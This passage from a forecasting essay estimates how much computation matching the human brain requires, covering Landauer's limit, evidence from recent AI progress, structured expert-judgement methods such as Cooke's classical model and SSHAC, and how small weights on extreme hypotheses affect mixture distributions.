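Physics limits how much ordinary computation a brain can do on its energy supply. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information always produces heat. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. Beforehand the bit had two equally likely states, which gives it an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Afterwards it has one possible state and no entropy. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2, and at temperature T that means a quantity of heat

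E = kT ln 2

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, E, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

To convert this to FLOP/s, a forecaster has to decide how many bits each operation erases. An ordinary addition turns two numbers into one, so it loses about one number's worth of information unless the machine keeps a copy of the inputs. If each operation erases one bit, the ceiling is 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If the numbers have 8 bits each, which Carlsmith guesses is precise enough for synapses, the ceiling is about 10^21 FLOP/s, which he thought the requirement was unlikely to exceed.

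Carlsmith also cites a looser bound of 1.6 × 10^22, which Anders Sandberg calculated in 2016 from a minimum of 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. That minimum is too low, and it equals what the formula gives with a base-10 logarithm instead of the natural one.

| Operations per second | Least power at 1 bit each | Least power at 8 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 (top of the spike-based range) | 0.0003 watts | 0.002 watts |
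| 2 × 10^21 (seven-layer network) | 6 watts | 48 watts |
| 10^24 (detailed compartmental model) | 3 kilowatts | 24 kilowatts |
| 10^27 (microtubule switching) | 3 megawatts | 24 megawatts |

If the brain performed 10^27 ordinary operations a second, it would use at least 150,000 times its energy budget, and the heat would raise its temperature by about 600 degrees in the first second. Sandberg and Bostrom report Tuszynski's 2006 microtubule estimate as 10^28 FLOP/s, which would also exceed the budget, but Carlsmith reports it as 10^21, which roughly fits.

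Carlsmith cites a 1998 estimate by Simon Laughlin and colleagues that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum energy for the information they handle. If the brain used all of its 20 watts to process information at that efficiency, it would handle roughly 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^16 bits a second. Bits and FLOP are different units, but this range is close to the spike-based one, and it comes from energy measurements on cells instead of a count of synapses.

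Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument from Landauer's limit airtight, partly because the limit restricts only how many bits the brain can erase, and simulating a physical process can take far more FLOP than the number of bits the process erases. A glass of water at room temperature uses no power, yet a program that tracked each of its molecules would need an enormous amount of compute. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10^43 FLOP/s is for tracking every molecule in the brain, so Landauer's argument doesn't contradict it. This would matter to a forecast only if cognition depended on the fine detail of some process that takes little energy to run but a great many FLOP to simulate.

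### Operations that erase nothing

Some operations have no minimum energy requirement because they lose no information. The controlled-NOT, for example, takes two bits and flips the second if the first is 1. Applying it again restores the original pair, so no information is lost. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a machine can do any computation reversibly. It keeps a record of its intermediate results, copies the answer, and then runs backwards to clear the record.

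A brain that computed reversibly could in principle exceed 10^27 operations a second on 20 watts. But reversible machines work best when they run slowly and with almost no friction, and neurons dissipate at least 100,000 times the minimum energy. The classical microtubule models aren't reversible either.

Quantum operations are reversible until a measurement or collapse, so Orch OR stays well within the energy limit. In the 40-cycle version, each collapse sets the states of about 2 × 10^10 tubulins. If each tubulin erases a bit, 40 collapses a second erase 8 × 10^11 bits, which takes a few billionths of a watt. The energy limit is therefore evidence against 10^27 classical operations, but not against quantum computation in the same proteins.

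Quantum operations can avoid Landauer's limit only while the quantum states stay isolated. Decoherence leaks information into the surroundings, and a quantum computer that corrects the resulting errors has to erase its record of them, which takes energy. Supporters who rely on this argument still have to answer the objection that superpositions in a neuron last nanoseconds at best.

### AI progress as evidence

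When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, no AI could do most of the tasks he cared about. His examples included solving a complex software problem within an hour, reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week, and earning a perfect score on a new set of Putnam mathematics competition problems within six hours. AI systems now do a lot of demanding intellectual work, and forecasters can look at how much compute those systems use.

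Anthropic's Claude models are among the strongest of these systems. Most of those released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. The figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, cautions that the largest models could have used more, since Kaplan's claim covers only "most" of the models.

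By the earlier estimate, a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^24 FLOP while growing up, so the 10^26 FLOP used to train these models equals a hundred such lifetimes. If the brain runs at 10^21 FLOP/s, one lifetime comes to 10^30 FLOP, ten thousand times what training the models took. At 10^27 FLOP/s, it comes to 10^36 FLOP, ten billion times what training them took. If either higher figure is right, software can do a good deal of what educated people do, even though training it took a tiny fraction of the computation that people's brains use to learn the same things.

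The speed of a running model is more directly comparable with the brain's. Nesov guesses that one line of large Claude models uses about 450 billion parameters for each token, or word fragment. At two FLOP per parameter, that is about 10^12 FLOP per token, or about 10^14 FLOP/s for a model that writes 100 tokens a second. Even if his guess were a thousand times too low, the model would still run ten thousand times slower than 10^21 FLOP/s. Reaching that speed would take about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common data-centre model, working together. If an AI finishes a task as fast as a person would on fewer chips than that, the task doesn't need 10^21 FLOP/s.

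Mathematics is especially relevant here because Penrose thought that no computer could have mathematical understanding. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, within the contestants' time limit, which was enough for a gold medal. In 2026, AI systems proved famous open conjectures.

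Penrose's argument is about whether a mathematician can see that a whole system of rules is consistent, so a machine that finds proofs inside such a system doesn't refute it. But forecasters care about whether AI can prove theorems, and ordinary computation has turned out to be good at that.

A defender of high estimates can reasonably reply that these models learned from text people wrote. Perhaps human brains did the computationally demanding part of the work when they developed language and mathematics, and the models only learned the results. Proofs of open conjectures weren't in that text, although many of the ideas they build on presumably were. More importantly for a forecaster, developers can already use the text. If brains needed 10^27 operations a second to produce it, AI developers don't have to repeat that computation.

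*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures from Kaplan that bear on whether researchers are still finding methods that need less compute. Three successive OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. The scores show that a better way of training can raise ability substantially without a better underlying text predictor, but not how much compute OpenAI saved, because reinforcement learning uses compute too.

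### One update, worked through

For tasks that AI already does, the evidence comes close to showing that it doesn't need more compute. Forecasters mostly care about tasks that AI doesn't do yet, and for those they have to update the probability that it will need more.

Suppose a forecaster in 2020 gave 5% to the claim that the tasks in her forecast need more than 10^21 FLOP/s, which fits Carlsmith's "under 10%". She now judges that the progress since 2020 would be ten times less likely if the claim were true than if it were false, a likelihood ratio of one tenth. Multiplying her original odds of 1 to 19 by one tenth gives 1 to 190, or a credence of about 0.5%.

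The ratio is a judgement, and the result depends heavily on it. With a ratio of one half she ends at 2.6%, and with one hundredth at 0.05%. AI was always going to do the tasks that need the least compute first, so the remaining tasks are the ones most likely to need a lot. That is a reason not to set the ratio much below one tenth. She also can't multiply by another tenth each time a model proves another theorem, because the successes are closely related and the first few already provided most of the evidence about unfinished tasks.

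AI's successes in mathematics were about as likely whether or not tubulins switch ten million times a second, so the likelihood ratio for that claim is close to 1, and the forecaster's credence in it should stay the same. Those successes have instead lowered her credence that the tasks need the processing attributed to microtubules, or that no other method can do the same job with less compute. Confirming large-scale processing in microtubules would not reverse that update.

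### Weaknesses that could still support a high requirement

Visual perception is an obvious candidate. Models that solve hard problems in text still sometimes misread pictures that people find easy.

This could mean that seeing requires more computation than the models have, but the cause could instead be the images a model trained on or the way it divides a picture into patches. Letting the model reason for longer wouldn't settle the question, because that adds compute only after the model has turned the picture into a set of numbers.

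The pattern also fits the high-compute hypotheses badly. The neurons that handle language contain microtubules, as do those that handle vision. If every neuron did 10^16 useful operations a second, models that do around 10^14 operations a second in total should be failing at everything.

This conclusion would change only if errors in vision fell steadily as developers gave the visual part of a model more FLOP/s, and hardly fell when they improved its data or design. Even then, a gap that closed with ten times the compute would support only a tenfold increase in the requirement. To support 10^21 FLOP/s, the gap would have to stay open through increases of a thousandfold and more.

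Learning is a more plausible reason that AI would need more compute. A child learns to talk from far fewer words than a language model reads, and one possible reason is that the brain does much more computation per word. Carlsmith considered learning among the largest uncertainties in his estimate. Kording, whom he interviewed, argued for basing the estimate of learning's computation on changes in ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's voltage, instead of on synapses. This would give a higher figure. A high requirement could still be right if the tasks in a forecast offer an AI very little to learn from and learning from little data takes vast computation.

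Artificial networks also tend to lose old skills when they train on new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Carlsmith said he could be persuaded by an argument that simple models of learning fail in a way like this and that only a more complicated, biologically plausible model succeeds. He had one candidate, a 2016 synapse model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi that stores each memory at several speeds so that new learning doesn't erase the old. Another team used it to help an artificial learning system in 2018, and the system ran about half as fast. Carlsmith's highest estimate for this model was about 100 FLOP for each spike that reaches a synapse, which keeps the estimate for the whole brain within 10^17 FLOP/s.

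## How can experts' disagreement be turned into a credence?

A forecaster estimating the probability that microtubules perform computation is unlikely to be an expert in all of physics, neuroscience and anaesthesiology, so she has to rely on experts who disagree. She can interview some of them and make up her own mind, count how many support each view, or use one of the formal procedures that engineers and climate scientists have developed for this problem.

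### Interviews

Carlsmith relied on informal interviews with his thirty or so experts and published notes of the conversations with their approval. He gave weight to their intuitions and speculations, and to factual claims he hadn't checked. He didn't try to find a representative sample. Some of the experts were specialists on a point he needed, others came through recommendations or professional connections, and all had to be willing to talk.

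Carlsmith deferred to the experts on some questions more than on others. The brain's energy budget limits its useful FLOP/s only if the brain gets no more than about one FLOP's worth of work from each bit it erases. The physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel expected this to be true. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP, the cell's main fuel, to do what one FLOP does. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 of these molecules a second, so this would limit it to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, thought the brain might compute partly through nearly reversible processes, which would weaken the limit. Carlsmith sided with the majority, but said he had also relied on his own judgement of the arguments.

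Carlsmith also followed computational neuroscientists in treating glia and drifting chemicals as secondary, though he suspected that this habit might come from outdated assumptions or the limits of experiments. Experts disagreed more about dendrites, so he had to weigh the arguments himself. Eric Jonas, for example, thought that active dendrites could conceivably add one to five orders of magnitude to the compute a simple model requires. Carlsmith left microtubules off his list of signalling mechanisms, partly for lack of time, so his credence of under 10% for requirements above 10^21 FLOP/s includes no separate estimate for them.

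Many of the experts told him that opinions in this area, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling, training, or wanting their own research to be important or manageable. He also had a vague impression that experts tend to favour either simplicity or complexity consistently. If so, ten experts who all expect simple models to work for synapses, dendrites and glia give him much less evidence than ten independent opinions would. Another careful reader of the same notes might have arrived at 3% or 20% instead of "under 10%", and no calculation would show which was right.

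### Polls

The poll at the 2007 workshop was also informal. It put the detail needed for brain emulation at a level that would take 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. The participants whom Sandberg and Bostrom thank include neuroscientists, an economist, several philosophers and specialists in nanotechnology. They had come to discuss how to build an emulation, and people who thought the project hopeless had little reason to attend. Two participants thought that more detail might be needed at first, and two others were more optimistic about simpler models. The poll gave a range but no probabilities. Sandberg and Bostrom's projections of supercomputer prices imply that a million dollars would buy enough computing power for the low end of the range in 2019 and for the high end in 2044.

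The closest thing to a poll on quantum theories of mind is *An academic survey on theoretical foundations* (Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues, 2022), a study of opinion among consciousness researchers, which analysed answers from 166 researchers who had attended the 2018 or 2019 meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. The researchers rated how promising ten theories were on a five-point scale, and quantum theories had the worst average rating. 14.3% of respondents called them promising, 53.9% called them not promising, and the rest were neutral.

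A forecaster can't use 14.3% as her credence. Respondents could call as many theories promising as they liked, and three theories each got more than half, so the percentages aren't shares of a single total. Francken and colleagues also didn't define "promising", and a researcher may find a theory promising while giving it a 5% chance of being true. The sample is another source of doubt. Graduate students made up 39% of it, and most respondents worked in neuroscience, psychology or philosophy, so the survey shows little about what physicists think of decoherence. The sample may also underrepresent people who favour quantum theories, because they have another conference series, which Hameroff helps organise. Finally, the question was about consciousness, so even a unanimous answer would leave open how much microtubules compute.

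Counting publications would be a worse way to set a credence. Scientific American published a comparison of theories of consciousness by the number of articles about each from 2007 to 2017, and cautioned that the counts most likely reflect interest rather than strength of evidence.

### One condition at a time

A forecaster can split a hypothesis into conditions and ask the relevant experts about each one. Physicists can estimate how long superpositions last in warm protein, neuroscientists whether a neuron's output depends on them, and computer scientists whether a method that needs less computation exists. The forecaster then multiplies the probabilities of the conditions, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold.

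For the microtubule hypothesis, illustrative credences of 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% in the four conditions gave a product of 0.3%. Nobody would notice an error of a factor of 1.5 in a judgement of this kind. But if all four credences are too low by that factor, the product should be 1.5%, and if all four are too high, it should be 0.06%. Four small errors in the same direction can therefore change the result by a factor of five.

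Dependence between the conditions can cause a larger error. If the forecaster asks four experts one question each, each expert will probably answer without assuming that the other conditions hold. Multiplying their answers is correct only if the conditions are independent, and these aren't. If cognition does use all that processing, evolution probably had trouble finding a method that uses less, so the 30% probability that no such method exists should rise. If the four conditions tended to be true together, the joint probability could be as high as 10%, the smallest of the four answers and more than thirty times their product. If some conditions tended to rule out others, it could be zero.

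Splitting a disputed claim into more steps also tends to lower the product of the steps' probabilities, because people are reluctant to give any step 99%. Ten steps at 90% each come to 35%, even if the same person would have given the whole claim 70%.

Dependence has the opposite effect, lowering the combined probability, when any one of several conditions would be enough. Carlsmith lists eight ways in which his estimate could be too low, including dendrites or learning that need more computation than he assumed, and finer timing. If each had a 5% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that at least one was true would be 34%. But he points out that a brain whose synapses are too complicated to simplify probably has dendrites that are too complicated as well. If all eight were true or false together, the chance would be 5%.

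### Cooke's classical model

Forecasters need to know whose probabilities to trust. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a procedure that tests the experts first. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a review of the field, describes his "classical model" as a generalisation of earlier opinion pools, which take weighted averages of experts' distributions.

The experts answer questions about the quantities the analyst wants to know, as well as seed questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a value that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, a median, and a value that she thinks has a 95% chance of being too high. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), which used the model, the experts gave their estimates to a facilitator in confidence, and the researchers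 presented the judgements and weights without identifying them.

An expert's three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If her probabilities are good, about 5% of the true values will fall below her lowest number, 45% in each of the two middle bins and 5% above her highest. The calibration score measures how far the results depart from this. With N seed questions, p_k for the expected share in bin k and s_k for the actual share, the analyst calculates

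T = 2N × Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k)

T is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score C is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom would be at least as large as T. This is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's numbers and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. If r_k is the fraction of that range covered by the expert's bin k, then

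I = average over the seed questions of Σ p_k ln(p_k / r_k)

An expert's information score, I, is higher when she concentrates her probability in a small part of the range. Her weight is proportional to C × I if her calibration score, C, reaches a cut-off, and zero otherwise. The analyst tries different cut-offs, scores each resulting combination on the seed questions as though it were another expert, and keeps the one that scores highest.

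Suppose three experts answer 20 seed questions, and that the range for every question, after rescaling, runs from 0 to 100.

| Expert | True values in the four bins | Calibration | Typical answers (5%, 50%, 95%) | Information | Weight before cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 8, 9, 2 | 0.83 | 25, 50, 75 | 0.37 | 72% |
| Y | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 40, 50, 60 | 1.15 | 28% |
| Z | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 45, 50, 55 | 1.76 | 0.06% |

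Two of the 20 true values should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's outer numbers. X had three outside, Y had six and Z had ten. Z gave the narrowest ranges, so her information score is about five times X's, but her calibration score is about 6,000 times smaller. The weights therefore depend mostly on calibration, and almost any cut-off would remove Z.

The calibration score assumes that the seed questions are independent. If ten of them ask for the same indicator in ten regions, and something unusual happened that year, a good expert will miss all ten and look badly calibrated. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated this and found that a test meant to reject 5% of perfectly calibrated experts could reject as many as 68%. In three social-science studies that Calleo re-analysed, 18 to 21 seed questions held about as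 much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the experts' errors on every pair of questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, then no set of questions, however large, holds more information than about 15 independent ones.

### Delphi, Sheffield and SSHAC

Cooke's model combines the experts' answers without trying to make them agree. Other procedures have the experts learn from one another first.

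Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A coordinator sends the experts a questionnaire, returns an anonymous summary of the responses, often with the reasons for extreme ones, and asks the experts to revise their answers. After a few rounds the coordinator usually reports the median. Anonymity keeps people from deferring to the most senior person. But the summary also shows everyone where the middle of the group is, so the answers may converge even if nobody has learned anything.

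In the Sheffield method, which Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan developed, each expert first writes down a private judgement. The facilitator then shows everyone's answers, the experts argue about the differences, and the group settles on one distribution. To discourage them from simply averaging their views, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. The method needs no seed questions, but the result depends on a good facilitator and on nobody dominating the discussion.

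The SSHAC process is named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which published its guidance for US nuclear sites in 1997. Seismologists often champion rival models of the same earthquakes, so the committee separated proponents, who argue for a particular model, from evaluators, who must consider all the models and assign each a weight. The process aims to represent the range of views a well-informed technical community would hold. In its most demanding version, a facilitator leads a panel of evaluators through several workshops and then combines their distributions. The evaluators usually get equal weights because the workshops are meant to leave them equally well informed.

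### Volcanoes at Yucca Mountain

The US Department of Energy used a process like this in the 1990s at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where it planned to bury nuclear waste. Small, geologically young volcanoes lie nearby, and geologists disagreed about where and how often new ones might form. The department's contractor, Geomatrix, recruited ten earth scientists, who attended workshops and field trips and heard from proponents of the rival models. Each then modeled the rate and location of future eruptions, assigning probabilities to the alternatives, and Geomatrix gave all ten equal weight.

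The combined distribution, published in 1996, put the mean annual chance that rising magma would cut through the repository at 1.5 × 10^-8. The 90% range ran from 5.4 × 10^-10 to 4.9 × 10^-8, almost two orders of magnitude. The rules for the site let the department leave out events with less than one chance in 10,000 of happening in 10,000 years, which is 10^-8 per year. The mean was just above that threshold, so volcanism stayed in the safety analysis.

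Most of the spread came from the uncertainty experts expressed about their own models, and less from differences between experts, so the choice of weights mattered relatively little. For quantum computation in microtubules, though, the weights almost entirely determine the answer, because a convinced supporter and a convinced critic may each be nearly certain.

### Ice sheets

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, used Cooke's model on a question where computer simulations were unreliable. Twenty-two experts estimated how much melting ice from Greenland and from West and East Antarctica would add to sea level, and their answers to seed questions determined their weights. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a later analysis of the same elicitation,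 reproduces a question about Greenland under 5°C of global warming by 2100. It asked experts for 5%, 50% and 95% values, in millimetres of sea level, for snow accumulation, meltwater runoff and ice discharge into the sea.

With 5°C of warming, the median contribution from the ice sheets by 2100 was 51 centimetres and the 95th percentile was 178. With 2°C, these were 26 and 81. Including the expansion of warming water and the melting of glaciers, the 95th percentile for total sea-level rise under 5°C was over 2 metres. By 2200, the 95th percentile for the ice sheets alone was 7.5 metres.

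The researchers also asked how the processes depend on one another, since whatever makes one ice sheet discharge faster than expected may also affect its neighbours. Including these dependences raised the estimates by about 15%, much less than the thirtyfold error possible in the microtubule example. The effect is smaller mainly because contributions to sea level are added, whereas the probabilities of the conditions in the microtubule example are multiplied.

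The experts had to allow for processes that nobody understands well. The *Plain language summary* from GlobalMass, the project behind the study, mentions one called "marine ice cliff instability", in which tall cliffs at the edge of an ice sheet would collapse under their own weight and expose new cliffs behind them. An expert who thought this plausible could raise her 95% value without having to give a separate probability that the theory was right.

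This works for a hypothesis that an expert gives 10% or 20%, but the estimate implied by a hypothesis she gives 1% would lie beyond her 95% value and might not change any of her three numbers. A neuroscientist with a 1% credence that the brain performs 10^27 FLOP/s could give the same answers in Cooke's standard format as one with no credence in that figure. The analyst would have to ask about the hypothesis directly, or ask for the 99% and 99.9% values as well.

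The analyst's choices also matter most in the tails. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* converted experts' judgements about Antarctica into full distributions, assuming uniform, beta or normal shapes, and the projections differed considerably, especially in the tails. With the normal shape, the 90% range was 0.14 to 0.55 metres by 2100. An earlier ice-sheet elicitation had already led to a dispute about how to combine experts' answers. Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal proposed an alternative to the original approach, and Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) responded with further analysis in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*.

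### Performance weights against equal weights

Cooke's scores do reflect some expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which Cooke and Louis Goossens compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students. The teachers scored significantly better on both calibration and information on technical questions.

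The same article reports Cooke and Goossens's comparison of three ways of combining experts' judgements in 45 studies. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 studies, and higher than both equal weights and the single best expert in 27. But the score was calibration multiplied by information, which the model also uses to set its weights, and the researchers calculated it on the same seed questions that had produced the weights. Because the method optimises its score on those questions, it should be expected to do well on them.

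A fairer test sets the weights with some of the seed questions and scores the result on the others. Abigail Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies in their 2017 paper, *Cross validation for the Classical Model of structured expert judgment*. When they used 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weights had a higher combined score for calibration and information than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. The advantage came from narrower distributions, which were about twice as informative on the held-back questions but less well calibrated. A planner who needs a precise estimate may accept that trade. A forecaster worried about an extreme possibility has more reason to prefer equal weights, because she is trying to avoid a distribution that is too narrow.

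The number of seed questions also limits the method. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe's argument that ten seed questions are too few to show whether an expert is calibrated. They also argue that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Calleo found that allowing for moderate dependence between seed questions moved more than 5% of the total weight between experts in 29% to 44% of 45 published studies. That dependence was enough to cut the effective number of questions by 20% to 50%.

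Performance weights help most when some of the experts are unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested this with panels of language models, which can answer far more seed questions than people will. Equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong but fragile when unreliable ones were added, and Cooke's weights could identify them. A panel of established physicists is more like the panels of strong models, at least on questions within physics.

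### Seed questions for a disputed hypothesis

No one can write a seed question about whether microtubules compute, because no one knows the answer to any question of quite that kind. An analyst could instead ask about quantities that researchers have measured but not yet published, such as the number of synapses in a newly scanned piece of cortex. A good score would show that an expert knows how uncertain she is about neuroanatomy, but it would be weaker evidence about her judgement of a theory that most of her colleagues reject.

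Forecasts of experiments bear more directly on the dispute. In 2020, an analyst could have asked neuroscientists how small a network would be able to match the simulated layer 5 neuron within three years. By 2023, the answer was about 5,000 parameters, down from 10 million. Today she could ask whether a second laboratory will see the microtubule oscillations that Bandyopadhyay's group reported, or whether epothilone B will still delay anaesthesia in rats when a control group receives dummy injections on the same schedule. Supporters and critics would both have to commit to predictions before seeing the results.

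Even a long list of such questions couldn't check very small credences. Suppose an expert gives 0.1% to each of a hundred unrelated claims when she should have given 1%. There is a 37% chance that none turns out to be true, and her record would then look perfect. A forecaster choosing between 1% and 0.1% for a theory therefore can't expect any expert's record to show which to use.

### Which field, and which people

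If a panel has no seed questions and weights its experts equally, each field's weight depends on how many of its members are invited. Suppose physicists on average give quantum computation in microtubules a probability of 0.1%, and anaesthesiologists give it 10%. A panel of nine physicists and one anaesthesiologist would average 1.1%, while a panel with five of each would average 5%. Both panels are defensible, since the theory makes claims about both physics and anaesthesia.

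Splitting the question into parts removes part of this problem. Physicists are best placed to judge whether a superposition of 10^9 tubulins could last for a ten-millionth of a second. Anaesthesiologists can judge whether a drug's effect on microtubules explains its effect on patients. Neither field has special knowledge of whether AI could do the same job with less compute. When two fields claim expertise on the same question, the SSHAC approach is to have members of both act as evaluators, hear the same evidence and question each other before giving probabilities. If the two fields' answers still differ, the forecaster should report them separately, because an average would hide the disagreement.

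Advocates of a contested theory are often the people who know it best. Leaving out Hameroff and Penrose would remove the two people most familiar with Orch OR, but giving them an equal vote would let a few near-certain supporters dominate the average. They could instead serve as proponents in the SSHAC sense, making the case for the theory and correcting misunderstandings without setting the weights.

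Critics can have a stake too. A neuroscientist whose career rests on simple network models has reason to hope that neurons are simple, and Carlsmith's interviewees acknowledged this about their field.

The forecaster can also ask both sides for a likelihood ratio, which their stakes influence less than they influence their credences. A supporter who gives Orch OR 80% and a critic who gives it 0.1% might agree that a well-controlled delay in anaesthesia is only twice as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, because ordinary effects on microtubules could also cause a delay. That ratio would move the supporter to 89% and the critic to 0.2%. They would still be far apart, but the forecaster could apply the ratio to her own starting credence without choosing between theirs.

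## What does a small weight do in a mixture?

A forecaster who has settled on a credence for each hypothesis, whether from a panel or from her own judgement, still has to turn those credences into a forecast. The usual way is to build a mixture, which statisticians also call a linear pool. For each hypothesis, she writes down the probability distribution she would give the compute requirement if that hypothesis were certainly true. She then multiplies each distribution by her credence in the hypothesis and adds them together:

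p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + w₃p₃(x) + …

Here x is a possible value of the requirement, p₁, p₂ and so on are the separate distributions, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces the method back to at least 1961.

Averaging is the right formula when exactly one of several alternatives holds and nobody knows which. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the example of a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one and an 80% chance of being true of the other, and both readings are equally likely, its overall chance is 55%. Hypotheses about the brain fit this pattern as long as they don't overlap. If dendrites and microtubules both do heavy computation, the microtubules' requirement would be far larger than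 the dendrites', so the forecaster can count that case under microtubules.

### A worked example

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of the FLOP/s that a machine needs to match the brain. Each hypothesis gets a normal distribution over x with a standard deviation of 1, which puts about two thirds of its probability within a factor of ten of its centre.

| Hypothesis | Centre | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Spike-based estimate | 10^15 | 89% |
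| Heavy computation in dendrites | 10^20 | 10% |
| Computation in microtubules | 10^27 | 1% |

These weights are illustrative. The 10% for dendrites is probably too high, because much smaller networks have now matched the simulated neuron on which the highest estimates are based.

The median has half the probability below it. Nearly all of that half comes from the spike-based curve, which holds 89% of the total, so the median falls where 50/89, or 56%, of that curve lies below it. That point is 0.16 standard deviations above the curve's centre, at 10^15.2. The mean of the logarithm is 0.89 × 15 + 0.10 × 20 + 0.01 × 27, or 15.6. The 95th percentile has 5% of the probability above it. The microtubule curve supplies 1% and the dendritic curve supplies the other 4%, which is 40% of the dendritic curve, so the percentile falls at about 10^20.3.

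The arithmetic mean averages the FLOP/s figures themselves. If a quantity is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, its arithmetic mean is about 14 times its central value, because high values raise the average much more than low values reduce it. The microtubule hypothesis therefore contributes 0.01 × 14 × 10^27, or 1.4 × 10^26, to the mean. The dendritic hypothesis contributes 1.4 × 10^20 and the spike-based one about 1.3 × 10^16. The microtubule hypothesis has a weight of only 1% but accounts for all but about a millionth of the mean.

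The next table shows what happens if the forecaster drops the microtubule hypothesis and gives its 1% to the spike-based estimate.

| Summary | Microtubules at 0% | Microtubules at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10^15.1 | 10^15.2 |
| Mean of the logarithm | 15.5 | 15.6 |
| 95th percentile | 10^20.0 | 10^20.3 |
| 99th percentile | 10^21.3 | 10^23.8 |
| Probability of more than 10^21 | 1.6% | 2.6% |
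| Arithmetic mean | 1.4 × 10^20 | 1.4 × 10^26 |

A 1% weight on the microtubule hypothesis barely changes the median but multiplies the arithmetic mean by a million. The median depends only on how much probability lies on each side of it, so it would be the same whether the microtubule figure were 10^27 or 10^270. The mean of the logarithm shifts by the weight times the distance between the hypotheses in orders of magnitude, and 1% of 12 is 0.12. The arithmetic mean multiplies the weight by the ratio between the figures, which is 10^12. The microtubule hypothesis would dominate the arithmetic mean until its weight fell below about one in a hundred million.

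The arithmetic mean also depends heavily on the width of the microtubule curve, which is no better known than its weight. Doubling that curve's standard deviation to 2 raises the overall mean from 1.4 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^29.

High percentiles have a different problem, which is that a tiny change in a small weight can move them a long way. If the microtubule weight is 0.9%, the top 1% of the mixture's probability includes the whole microtubule curve and a little of the dendritic curve, so the 99th percentile falls near the top of the dendritic curve, at 10^22.3. If the weight is 1.1%, the top 1% lies entirely within the microtubule curve, so the percentile falls at that curve's lower end, at 10^25.7. The mixture has almost no probability between the two curves, so the percentile crosses the whole gap as the weight passes 1%. A change of 0.2 percentage points, far finer than anyone can judge,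 multiplies the answer by about 2,000.

### From FLOP/s to years

If the microtubule hypothesis were true, it would delay AI by 21.6 years at 1.8 years per order of magnitude, the slower of the two rates given earlier. Giving it a weight of 1% delays the mean date by about 0.2 years, or eleven weeks, and the median date by about ten days. The dendritic hypothesis delays the mean date by 0.9 years, over four times as much, although its estimate is ten million times lower.

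These conversions assume that training compute rises in proportion to the brain's speed. In Cotra's neural-network formula it rises faster, which would raise the eleven weeks to about twenty. Twenty weeks is still small compared with the other uncertainties in the forecast.

The example also assumes that compute can keep growing until it reaches any requirement. If growth stops first, the high-compute branch has no date, so there is no mean date either. Similarly, any weight, however small, on Penrose's claim that no computer can do what the mind does makes the mean requirement infinite. If the weight is small, the median still exists, as does every percentile below the part of the distribution the claim takes up.

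### Which summary for which decision

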